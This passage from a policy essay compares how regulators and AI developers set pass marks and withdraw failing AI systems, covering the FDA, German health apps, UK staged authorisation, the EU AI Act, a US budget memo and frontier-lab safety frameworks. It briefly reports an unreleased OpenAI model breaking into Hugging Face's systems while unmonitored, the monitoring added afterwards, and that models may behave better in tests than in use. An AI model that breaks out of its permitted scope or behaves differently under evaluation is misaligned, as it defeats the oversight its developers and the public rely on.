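Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis by Lee and colleagues that linked 6% of 950 AI devices to recalls. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which suggests that more testing before sale might have caught some of the problems.

In American device regulation, "recall" covers repairs and software updates as well as removal, so many of the recalled products may have stayed in use. The low recall rate might mean that few devices are defective, or that few defects are found because hospitals rarely notice missed cases.

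Most recalls are voluntary. The FDA can order one if a device is reasonably likely to cause serious harm or death, but a device that works as designed but helps nobody would not normally meet that test. By contrast, the FDA withdrew the drug Makena mainly because its maker had failed to show a benefit.

Cancelling a 510(k) clearance is also difficult. In 2008 the FDA cleared Menaflex, an implant for damaged knees. The agency later decided the clearance had been a mistake and rescinded it. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA should have used the formal procedure for reclassifying a device, which requires notice and public comment. Menaflex contained no AI, but the FDA had cleared it through the same route as nearly all AI devices.

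### Germany's deadline for health apps

Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe certain apps and web programs, known as DiGA. Public insurers, which cover about nine in ten people, pay for them. Many are courses of therapy for conditions such as depression, insomnia or back pain, and a DiGA does not have to use AI. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM) decides which apps are listed as DiGA.

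Every app must first qualify as a medical device and meet rules on safety, data protection and quality. The company can apply for a permanent listing if it already has a comparative study showing a benefit. The benefit may be medical, such as fewer symptoms, or an improvement in care that matters to patients, such as making it easier for them to manage their own treatment.

A company without such a study can apply for a provisional listing. It must submit early data that make a benefit plausible, along with a trial plan from an independent scientific institution. It then has 12 months to produce the evidence, which BfArM can extend by up to another 12. BfArM makes the listing permanent if the evidence is good enough and otherwise removes the app. After a removal, the company must wait at least a year and bring new evidence to reapply. Apps in a higher risk class cannot use the provisional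 route.

This arrangement includes nearly everything in the hospital's rule and adds a comparator and an independent judge. The company also bears the burden of proof, since missing evidence counts as failure. A German app's provisional listing has an end date from the start, unlike Makena's approval.

By the end of 2024, BfArM had listed nearly 70 apps, according to the national association of public insurers. About a dozen had enough evidence for a permanent listing at the outset, and the rest entered provisionally. Most of the provisional apps that BfArM had decided on by then had become permanent. Removal is also a normal part of this system. About nine apps had left the list, though not all because of failed trials, since a company can also withdraw an app for commercial reasons.

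The threshold is easier to meet than it sounds. Many of the trials compare an app with usual care or a waiting list, and patients who know which group they are in report their own symptoms. This can make an app look better than it is, because people given something new often expect to improve.

Insurers also bear much of the cost of failure. A company can largely set its own price for the first year, often several hundred euros for a three-month prescription, and the price it later negotiates with insurers is usually much lower. It can therefore charge the most for an app while nobody knows whether the app works. A 2024 reform partly addresses this by tying at least a fifth of the negotiated price to measured results.

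Removing an app from the list is easier partly because it only ends the app's public funding. The app can stay on sale as a medical device, so BfArM doesn't have to prove that it is dangerous or take it away from people willing to pay for it. Ending public payment may be a proportionate penalty for a product whose main fault is that it doesn't help, but it would be inadequate for one that injures people.

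### Britain's L-plates

Britain may soon give AI devices their own provisional stage. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission on healthcare AI in 2025. In its September 2026 report, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) wrote that any technology "has to prove its worth".

The commission's main idea for new models is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and within tight limits, and it would get fuller authorisation once it had proved safe and performed well in real use. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early users could be healthcare providers that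 had shown they were ready to manage AI.

The commission also wants devices monitored throughout their life, with more regular performance reports and a process for manufacturers to report when performance declines. Companies that broke the rules could face fines. Many AI products currently get little outside scrutiny because their makers declare them Class I, the lowest-risk category.

MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) confirms that the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October. However, Robinson's *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the government will only "explore" staged authorisation and has yet to publish a full implementation plan, which is due by spring 2027.

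Draft guidance on updates to AI devices is due by the end of December 2026. British device law does not yet formally provide for American-style change control plans, but the MHRA supports their use, according to its *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*. The NHS has already tried the idea on a tool built on a large language model, according to its *Exploring the future of medical device regulation with the MHRA's AI Airlock*.

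The comparison with learner drivers is helpful, but a learner has to pass a driving test with a published list of faults and a pass mark. MHRA's summary explains what a successful model would gain, but it sets no minimum performance and, unlike the German scheme, no deadline for removing an unsuccessful one.

Disputes could also delay a removal. *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) records a suggestion for faster dispute procedures, so that long court cases would not disrupt early access. The same procedures should cover companies that challenge a removal, as Makena's owner did.

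Monitoring AI medical devices will require staff as well as legal powers. Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, a charity that did research for the commission, said the real test would be whether the health service has the capacity, skills and systems to do it.

### Generative AI devices

A system that examines retinas does one task, so a few figures can describe how well it performs. A chatbot that discusses symptoms can make many more kinds of mistakes, and the right answer may depend on what the patient mentioned earlier. In 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments. The paper set no binding rules.

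The FDA proposed assessing AI medical devices by how independently they act and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It suggested testing devices on benchmarks and then confirming their performance in clinical settings. It also said that an instruction is still an instruction if "talk to your doctor" is added to it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, supported the two scales but wanted clearer criteria for placing a device on them. It worried that a small change in how the FDA describes a device could greatly change what the company has to do. It argued that the scales should guide how much evidence a company needs, but should not automatically determine which approval route it must use.

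The Chamber's most useful objection was to broad claims of "competency". It wanted companies to test specific tasks instead, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when a case is urgent. The Chamber has an interest in lighter regulation, but this proposal is close to asking for a success criterion. A claim that a chatbot tells at least 95% of users with stroke symptoms to call an ambulance is easier to disprove than a claim that it is as competent as a junior doctor.

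A test of urgency, like the invented hospital's rule, also needs a limit on false alarms. The Chamber pointed out that a device can do harm by sending people to hospital unnecessarily or by failing to send those who need to go.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The Chamber would probably agree. The difficult decisions are how much evidence to require at each level of risk and what to do about a device that later performs badly.

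### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has let AI systems make some prescribing decisions. One company's system can renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. On 5 October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, so most mistakes should do limited harm.

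A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, the physician reviews the AI's decisions afterwards. Beyond that, the physician checks only a weekly sample. The state has therefore set out in writing how supervision will loosen, which the British plan does not yet do.

However, these steps depend on how many patients the AI has treated, and the schedule alone doesn't specify any result that would stop the pilot. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in 200, there would be about a 61% chance of no such mistake among the first 100 patients. If the physician had to correct 30 of the first 100 prescriptions, someone would presumably intervene, but the schedule doesn't specify whether to do so after five corrections or ten. Utah could keep the AI in the first stage until the physician has corrected fewer than a stated number of the last 100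 prescriptions, and end the pilot if the AI has not met that standard by a set date.

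## What do existing AI laws and government rules require?

The EU AI Act and a US budget office memorandum both require tests before certain AI systems go into use, and both can force a system out of use, but neither sets a pass mark. The Act covers companies and public bodies, but its main testing duties will not apply until December 2027. The memorandum covers only US federal agencies, and its deadline passed in April 2026, so people can already see what agencies did with systems that fell short.

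### The EU's "probabilistic thresholds"

The AI Act's testing duties apply to high-risk AI systems, and general-purpose models have separate rules. Some high-risk systems are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices and lifts. The rest are for uses listed in an annex, including hiring, exam marking, credit scoring, welfare benefits and policing. Most of the duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system.

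Under Article 9, the provider must identify the system's risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to a level "judged to be acceptable", and test the system before it goes on sale. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9* requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose". The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold", but the natural reading is a limit expressed as a rate, such as missing no more than 20% of cases.

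Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and decides that the software must shortlist at least 80% of the well-qualified ones. A first test gives 71%. The company can improve the software, or it can decide that 70% is appropriate after all, write that down and run a fresh test. Article 9 allows testing at any time during development and doesn't specify what the thresholds must be "prior" to, so either way the company could show a threshold set before the final test. A public registry like the one for drug trials would reveal the change, but the article doesn't require one.

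Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life and leaves the provider to choose that level. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, but it doesn't have to set a minimum level.

The provider must also declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. This may be the more useful duty, because a buyer can test the system on its own data and complain if the result is much worse than the declared figure, as the Michigan researchers did with Epic's sepsis model.

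Both articles are mainly about safety and accuracy. Neither requires the provider to compare the system with current practice or to show that anyone is better off. The company in the example would not have to show that employers who use its software hire better people, or that the software does better than a recruiter reading the applications.

For most of the listed uses, the provider also assesses its own system. It compiles a technical file, checks the system against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that the system complies. An outside body must take part in assessing some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The provider of the applicant-ranking software would certify it without outside review, much as carmakers certify new cars in the United States.

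### Withdrawal under the AI Act

The Act is stricter about what happens after a failure. Under the European Commission's *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to think its system breaches the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate", even if no regulator has ordered it to. American drug companies have no such duty when a confirmatory trial fails.

The provider still makes the first judgement, and it may repair the system instead of withdrawing it. It is also unclear whether poor results in use amount to a breach. The thresholds in Article 9 apply to testing, and the article doesn't require withdrawal if performance later falls below them. A regulator could argue that a system whose accuracy has dropped well below the declared figure no longer meets Article 15, but the provider could reply that the lower accuracy is still appropriate.

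Article 79 covers providers that don't act. If a national market surveillance authority has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach, it must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company doesn't comply, the authority must restrict or remove the system in its own country. Other EU countries must then restrict or remove it too, unless one of them or the Commission objects within three months. Another article lets authorities act against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. A provider that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two.

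Fifteen working days is much shorter than the 30 months the FDA took to remove Makena, but that period starts only after the authority finishes its evaluation, which has no fixed deadline. The procedure also begins with a suspected danger, so it gives an authority little reason to investigate a product that is harmless but useless.

### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The high-risk rules were due to apply to the listed uses in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products in August 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

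The main reason was a lack of technical standards. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the Act, so the standards would settle many questions that the articles leave open. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published their first standard, on how AI providers should manage quality within their organisations. The others were still in development.

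The European Parliament approved the delay in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The aim was to prevent legal uncertainty, according to its press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026). This is a fair concern, since a small company might pay for a year of testing and then find that the standard calls for different tests.

Some critics of the Act were not satisfied with the changes either. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. She considers the changes mostly cosmetic and thinks the EU has only gained time, since companies will face much the same duties when the delay ends.

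One argument against the delay is that job applicants and benefit claimants must wait another 16 months for protection, and some may wait much longer. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Each month of delay therefore lets companies sell more systems that may never have to comply.

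The missing standards are also a weak excuse for delaying Article 9's testing rule. Providers choose their own metrics and thresholds under that rule, so they could have started without a standard, although they might have chosen poorly. Parliament could have kept the original date for that rule and for the declaration of accuracy, and postponed the rest.

### The American memorandum

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending and management, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on 3 April 2025. Its main purpose is to get agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum practices for high-impact AI, whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact,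 including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting, fraud detection in public benefits and federal hiring. It exempts national security systems and the intelligence agencies.

The memo requires an agency to test a high-impact system and write an impact assessment before deploying it. The assessment must state the expected benefit, "supported by specific metrics or qualitative analysis", and compare it with the agency's existing process. The EU's testing rule requires neither a statement of benefit nor a comparison. But because the memo allows qualitative analysis instead of metrics, an agency can write a paragraph about faster service without giving a number.

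Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train its operators, provide human oversight, offer appeals where appropriate and collect feedback. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place, after which they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact system that lacked them.

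The consequence is firm, but it depends on whether the agency has followed the procedures. Suppose an agency uses software to flag fraudulent benefit claims, and 19 out of 20 flags are wrong. The agency has completed the required practices if it has tested the software, recorded that figure, trained its staff, set up appeals and obtained an official's signature. An agency with a much more accurate tool but no appeals process would have to switch it off.

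The memo requires agencies to have a plan to discontinue high-impact AI that "is not performing at an appropriate level" until it complies. If an agency can't adequately reduce the risks, it must stop using the system. But the memo doesn't define an appropriate level, so the agency in the example could decide that one correct flag in 20 is good enough because investigators check every flag. The false fraud accusations from Michigan's MIDAS system show how much harm that decision could do if the checking failed.

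OMB had some reason to focus on procedures. It can check whether an impact assessment exists without knowing anything about the system's subject, such as colonoscopies or number plates, and no central office could set a sensible threshold for every federal use of AI. But OMB could have required each agency to write down its own threshold before testing and to stop using any system that missed it.

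### Pilots and waivers

A pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must still let people opt in or out when possible, and apply the practices "where practicable". An exemption for pilots is reasonable because an agency often can't find out whether a system helps without trying it. But the memo sets no maximum number of people or months, so a pilot can continue for a long time without anyone deciding whether the system helps. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the memo with the Biden administration's 2024 memo and reports that the exemption was new in 2025.

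The chief AI officer can also waive a practice for a system if following it would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must explain the decision in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. These controls are sensible, but the same officer is responsible for promoting AI in the agency and so has a reason to want the system in use.

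Agencies have seldom used waivers. FedScoop, a government technology news site, found one at the Department of Energy, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so the tool didn't need one. An agency that classifies a system this way avoids all the practices at once and doesn't have to renew the decision every year.

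### What agencies did by the deadline

Federal agencies reported about 3,600 uses of AI for 2025, of which 445 were high-impact. Their public inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the Brookings think tank. Outsiders can't tell from an empty field whether the agency skipped a test or ran it without reporting it.

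FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done by the 3 April 2026 deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the standards. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems, and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact systems, but its entries for the other two had no information about appeals.

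Some agencies had not finished meeting the memo's requirements. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency still had a deployed high-impact system that did not meet all the requirements, even though the memo required the agency to discontinue such systems.

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Transportation and Commerce had neither published an update nor replied to FedScoop. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days. But agencies had been preparing for broadly similar rules since the Biden administration's memo in March 2024.

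Homeland Security updated its inventory in July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that the department had filled in most of the entries on safeguards for its more than 50 high-impact systems. But Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had moved a number-plate tracking tool back to "pilot", though the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE gave no reason and deleted the tool's safeguard entries, which had all read "in-progress". If the tool qualifies as a pilot, it no longer needs the full set of practices.

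ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate from one to five how likely a non-citizen was to abscond while awaiting a decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, guessed that the tool had not helped as intended. She may be right, but ICE gave no explanation, so outsiders can't tell whether it dropped the tool for predicting badly, for lacking paperwork or for some unrelated reason. If ICE had published a success criterion in 2019, other agencies could have learned something from the retirement about whether such scores work.

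The deadline seems to have had an effect. Agencies filled in missing records and retired several systems around that time, although they might have retired some of them anyway. In FedScoop's reports, no agency said it had stopped using a system because its measured results were too poor.

### Reclassification and the "principal basis" test

An agency can decide that a system on the memo's list of presumed high-impact systems isn't high-impact. An official must explain the decision in writing to the chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary. Agencies made this decision for 110 systems in the 2025 inventory, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

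Many of these decisions may be right. Around the April deadline, the Department of Energy reclassified two general office assistants at one of its laboratories, which seem unlikely to be the main basis for decisions about anyone's rights. Brookings found that agencies kept the stricter label for 85% of the flagged systems it could match between 2024 and 2025, which suggests that agencies did not broadly try to escape the rules.

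Other cases are more troubling. Nine of the 32 systems that agencies downgraded in that comparison were used by the Justice Department for law enforcement. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* found that the health department had labelled just two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact. One system that lost its earlier safety label extracts information about parents separated from their children at the border. The department's reason was that the system only pulls data from notices and its output isn't a principal basis for any decision. Homeland Security gave a similar reason for a Palantir tool called ELITE, which it said produces only standardised address data.

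In July, Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and erased the safeguards it had recorded. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, called this perhaps the most troubling change in the inventory.

In August, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, went further and advised that most uses of AI to evaluate job applicants are not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's own review justifies the decision. It thought agencies had been too cautious, and that failing to adopt AI might be making hiring less efficient and lowering its quality.

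OPM's argument works if officials repeat the evaluation, but agencies use AI to evaluate applicants largely because reading every application takes too long. If a summary leaves out an applicant's best qualification, the official may never see it. OMB's memo also states that a system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. Quinn Anex-Ries, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that tools could now recommend candidates without the minimum safeguards.

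Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks it would be easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision-making process at all. That test would close the loophole but would also cover search engines and translation software. A narrower rule would cover any system that scores, ranks or recommends individual people.

An outside reviewer can catch some doubtful decisions about whether a system is high-impact. In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general reported on a pilot that looked for fraud in pandemic loans and was missing from the agency's inventory. Managers said it wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the agency accepted a recommendation to improve how it identifies such systems, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up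 its AI game* (2026).

### How the two regimes compare

| | EU AI Act | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the bar | The provider | The agency, which need not use a number |
| Who checks before use | The provider, for most listed uses | A reviewer inside the agency |
| Who checks afterwards | The provider and national authorities | The agency, which reports to OMB |
| What counts as failure | A breach of the Act's requirements | A missing practice, or performance below an undefined "appropriate level" |
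| What failure triggers | Correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall, and possibly a fine | The agency must stop using the system |

The American rule has the simpler consequence, since an agency can't keep a non-compliant system running while repairing it. But the rule relies on agencies to enforce it against themselves. The memo creates no rights for the public, so someone harmed by a non-compliant system can't use it to make the agency switch the system off. In Europe, anyone who suspects a breach will be able to complain to a national authority that can order the system withdrawn. How well this works will depend on whether the authorities have enough staff who can tell a weak threshold from a reasonable one.

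European providers will also be able to reclassify a system for one of the listed uses as not high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work. They must document their reasons, and an authority can overrule them. Unlike the American memo, the Act limits this exception by always treating a system for a listed use as high-risk if it profiles individual people. The software that ranks job applicants would therefore have to meet the EU's testing rule even if a recruiter reviewed every application, while a US agency following OPM's advice could use the same software without applying the memo's minimum practices.

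## Can general-purpose AI models be given a pass mark?

Software that ranks job applicants has one purpose, so its supplier can write down what it must achieve. The supplier may have built it on a general-purpose model that other customers use to write code, summarise medical notes or plan holidays. A success criterion for the model itself would have to cover all of these uses. The developer could average the model's scores across uses, but the average would depend on how much weight each use got, and a high average could reflect skills that a hospital doesn't need, such as planning holidays.

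Most proposals for testing general-purpose models limit how dangerous a model can be but don't test whether it is useful. A developer might have to show, for instance, that its model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. Leaving out usefulness matters less than it would for a drug, because customers can often see for themselves whether a model writes good code. Uses such as detecting sepsis, where failures are hard to notice, still need separate tests.

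### What approval regulation needs

In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) ask whether the system for approving medicines could work for frontier models. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's power to refuse permission based on the results. The power to refuse lets the regulator insist on good tests. Even a profitable drug company tries to stay on good terms with the regulator, because its future profits depend on products the regulator has yet to review. That incentive would probably be strong for AI developers too, since they replace their best models so often.

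The system depends on conditions that frontier models meet only partly. The regulator first has to know what the product is. A drug is a particular molecule, but a customer can train an AI model further on new data or connect it to new tools, and either may make it more dangerous. The regulator would have to decide which of these changes create a new product. It would also struggle to combine evidence from many versions of a model the way the FDA combines the experience of thousands of patients who took the same drug.

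AI models can also do damage before anyone sells them. A drug that fails its trials usually goes unused, whereas a thief could copy an unreleased model and run it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval before a large training run as well as before release. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in 2026 one of OpenAI's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Approval before sale would have come too late to prevent the break-in.

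It may be hard to say which company needs the approval. The developers of frontier models are few and well known, but cheaper training could allow many smaller companies to develop them. The companies that deploy the models also make decisions that affect safety, such as which safeguards to add, but they usually know less about the model than its developer does and can't test it as thoroughly.

Carpenter and Ezell consider measuring risk one of the two greatest obstacles. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can count cases in large trials. Nobody has a complete list of what a general-purpose model might do wrong, and nobody can estimate a probability for many of the harms people can imagine. Red-teaming helps, but testers tend to look for failures they have already thought of. Before the 2008 crisis, financial regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a large enough fall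 in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in ordinary use.

The other major obstacle is enforcement. The FDA can see that a drug trial is taking place, and outside experts help to design it. AI developers do much of their testing in private and document it inconsistently. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but no comparable workforce oversees AI developers. Even drug companies don't always do the studies they have agreed to. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

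A developer might also train a model in secret or move to a country with weaker rules, and a dangerous model can do harm across borders. Large training runs need so much computing power that regulators may be able to detect them through the companies that supply it. Detection will work less well if developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing power.

Carpenter and Ezell still don't reject approval regulation. They point out that the American system for medicines took most of a century to develop. A 1906 law let the government remove bad drugs from the market, but review before sale began only in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Researchers improved trial methods and statistics along the way. Regulators might similarly learn what to measure from lighter rules for AI, such as registration and incident reporting. Countries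 also won't necessarily compete to have the weakest rules. European drug regulation was once looser than American, but it became stricter.

The history of drug regulation suggests that regulators can learn, but slowly. The government dealt with bad drugs for 56 years before it required proof that new ones worked. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this gradual approach has a serious problem if the worst AI risks materialise first, because people may not be able to recover from them.

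### Should regulators test the model or the application?

AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* summarises a discussion among former officials, researchers, lawyers, doctors and journalists. The institute argues that drug-style tests work best on a finished application, where evaluators know what it is for and can check whether it is safe and effective. To test a base model the same way, they would have to identify every possible harm in advance. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, may be a better guide for base models. At a minimum, it wants developers to document their models and training data so that others can evaluate the applications built on them.

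The institute also wants developers to explain what benefit a system offers society, and it warns against measuring that benefit mainly by profit or growth. This would address the question of benefit, which limits on danger leave out, but it is much easier to do for a sepsis tool than for a model with many uses.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in *Safe before sale* (2023) for checks along the whole supply chain, including approval of the base model. The main reason is that a flaw in a base model can pass into every product built on it, and the companies making those products may be unable to find or fix it.

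The two positions are compatible if the tests have different aims. Only testing a sepsis tool itself can show whether it catches sepsis. But tests of applications would miss a criminal who uses a model to break into computers, since he won't seek approval, and would have missed the model that broke into Hugging Face, which was not part of any product on sale. A regulator could therefore check base models for a short list of severe dangers and leave benefits and ordinary errors to be measured in tests of each application. It would still have to decide what counts as a pass for a base model.

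### Safety cases

An alternative to a single test is to make the developer argue that its model is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For example, a developer might claim that its model can't help a novice make a nerve agent. It would support the claim with test results in which the model got essential steps wrong, and with evidence that the testers had tried hard to get correct answers. A reviewer could then challenge any part of the argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments consider using such documents to check whether companies comply with future rules. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called them "an aspirational north star" and doubted that it could yet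 make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. A safety case also still needs a threshold, since someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### How company frameworks work

Developers have meanwhile written their own rules. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. A capability threshold describes a dangerous ability that a model might have. If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards but may release the model once it considers them good enough, so reaching the threshold doesn't count as failing. Most companies describe their thresholds in words, though METR found that xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores.

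The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. If a model reaches the "High" level in a category such as cybersecurity, OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development. A group of OpenAI leaders recommends what to do, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision, which needs no approval from outside the company.

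The framework's most important test came in August 2026, when OpenAI paused work on a model called Astra after finding that it might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. On 1 September the company concluded that it had. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model, with the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. On 3 September OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). This is how the framework is supposed to work if the protections are adequate, but OpenAI also judged whether they were.

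Safeguards that depend on an estimate of a model's abilities can fail if the estimate is too low. According to Constantin, the model that broke into Hugging Face was running without monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated its abilities. OpenAI has since required a new kind of monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. The monitoring covers every token, or small piece of text, and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It increases computing use by about 20%. In August the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023.

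### What OpenAI publishes about its thresholds

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to comply with Californian and European law. It covers risks of severe harm, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or costs more than $1 billion, and sorts models into three tiers for each of several dangers.

For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI places a model in the middle tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year was a good decision. If OpenAI compared each new model with the best tools then on the market, each might add only a little help while the total kept growing.

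OpenAI also decides in advance which test scores indicate that a model may have reached a new tier, but its framework doesn't include those scores, so outsiders can't check the results against them. The final decision is "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI has some reason to keep this discretion, because tests can be wrong. It says it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule this out. But the same discretion would let it dismiss a bad score. The framework also sets no maximum acceptable probability for a severe incident, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to work to about one in a billion per flight hour.

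Several OpenAI executives and the company's safety group may propose changes to this framework, and the legal department oversees the process. Major changes go to a board committee, and OpenAI promises to publish them, with reasons, within 30 days after making them. The framework doesn't prevent OpenAI from changing a threshold that a model has just reached.

### How the companies have changed their commitments

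The other two leading developers also keep the main decisions inside the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 versions, reports that Anthropic took high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board. Google DeepMind sent its response plans to internal councils.

Some companies have since weakened their commitments. OpenAI's 2025 framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Time reported that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. That may be true, but if every company reasons this way, they will all end up with the standards of the least careful one.

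Companies have also tightened some rules, as with OpenAI's compulsory monitoring. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to some models that only its own staff would use.

Anthropic's policy also sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress, which can be met by either an observed or an expected acceleration. In its amended S-1 securities filing (November 2026), Anthropic reported reaching it "based on what we expect from future models". Acting on a forecast is sensible when safeguards take a long time to build, but it makes the threshold hard for outsiders to check, because they would need to see the evidence behind the forecast.

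### Risk acceptance in the EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning those that could affect large numbers of people. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer must write down how it will decide whether each risk is acceptable. It normally does so by defining risk tiers based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and it must leave a safety margin. It may go ahead only if the model meets the criteria. If the model doesn't, the developer has to reduce the risk, and may have to restrict, withdraw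 or recall the model.

The code therefore attaches a consequence to failing a written criterion, whereas OMB's memo for American agencies attaches one only to missing procedures. The code's main weakness is that the company chooses its own threshold, as it does under the AI Act's rule for high-risk systems. However, the Commission's AI Office receives the developer's framework and its report on each model, so it can challenge a lenient threshold.

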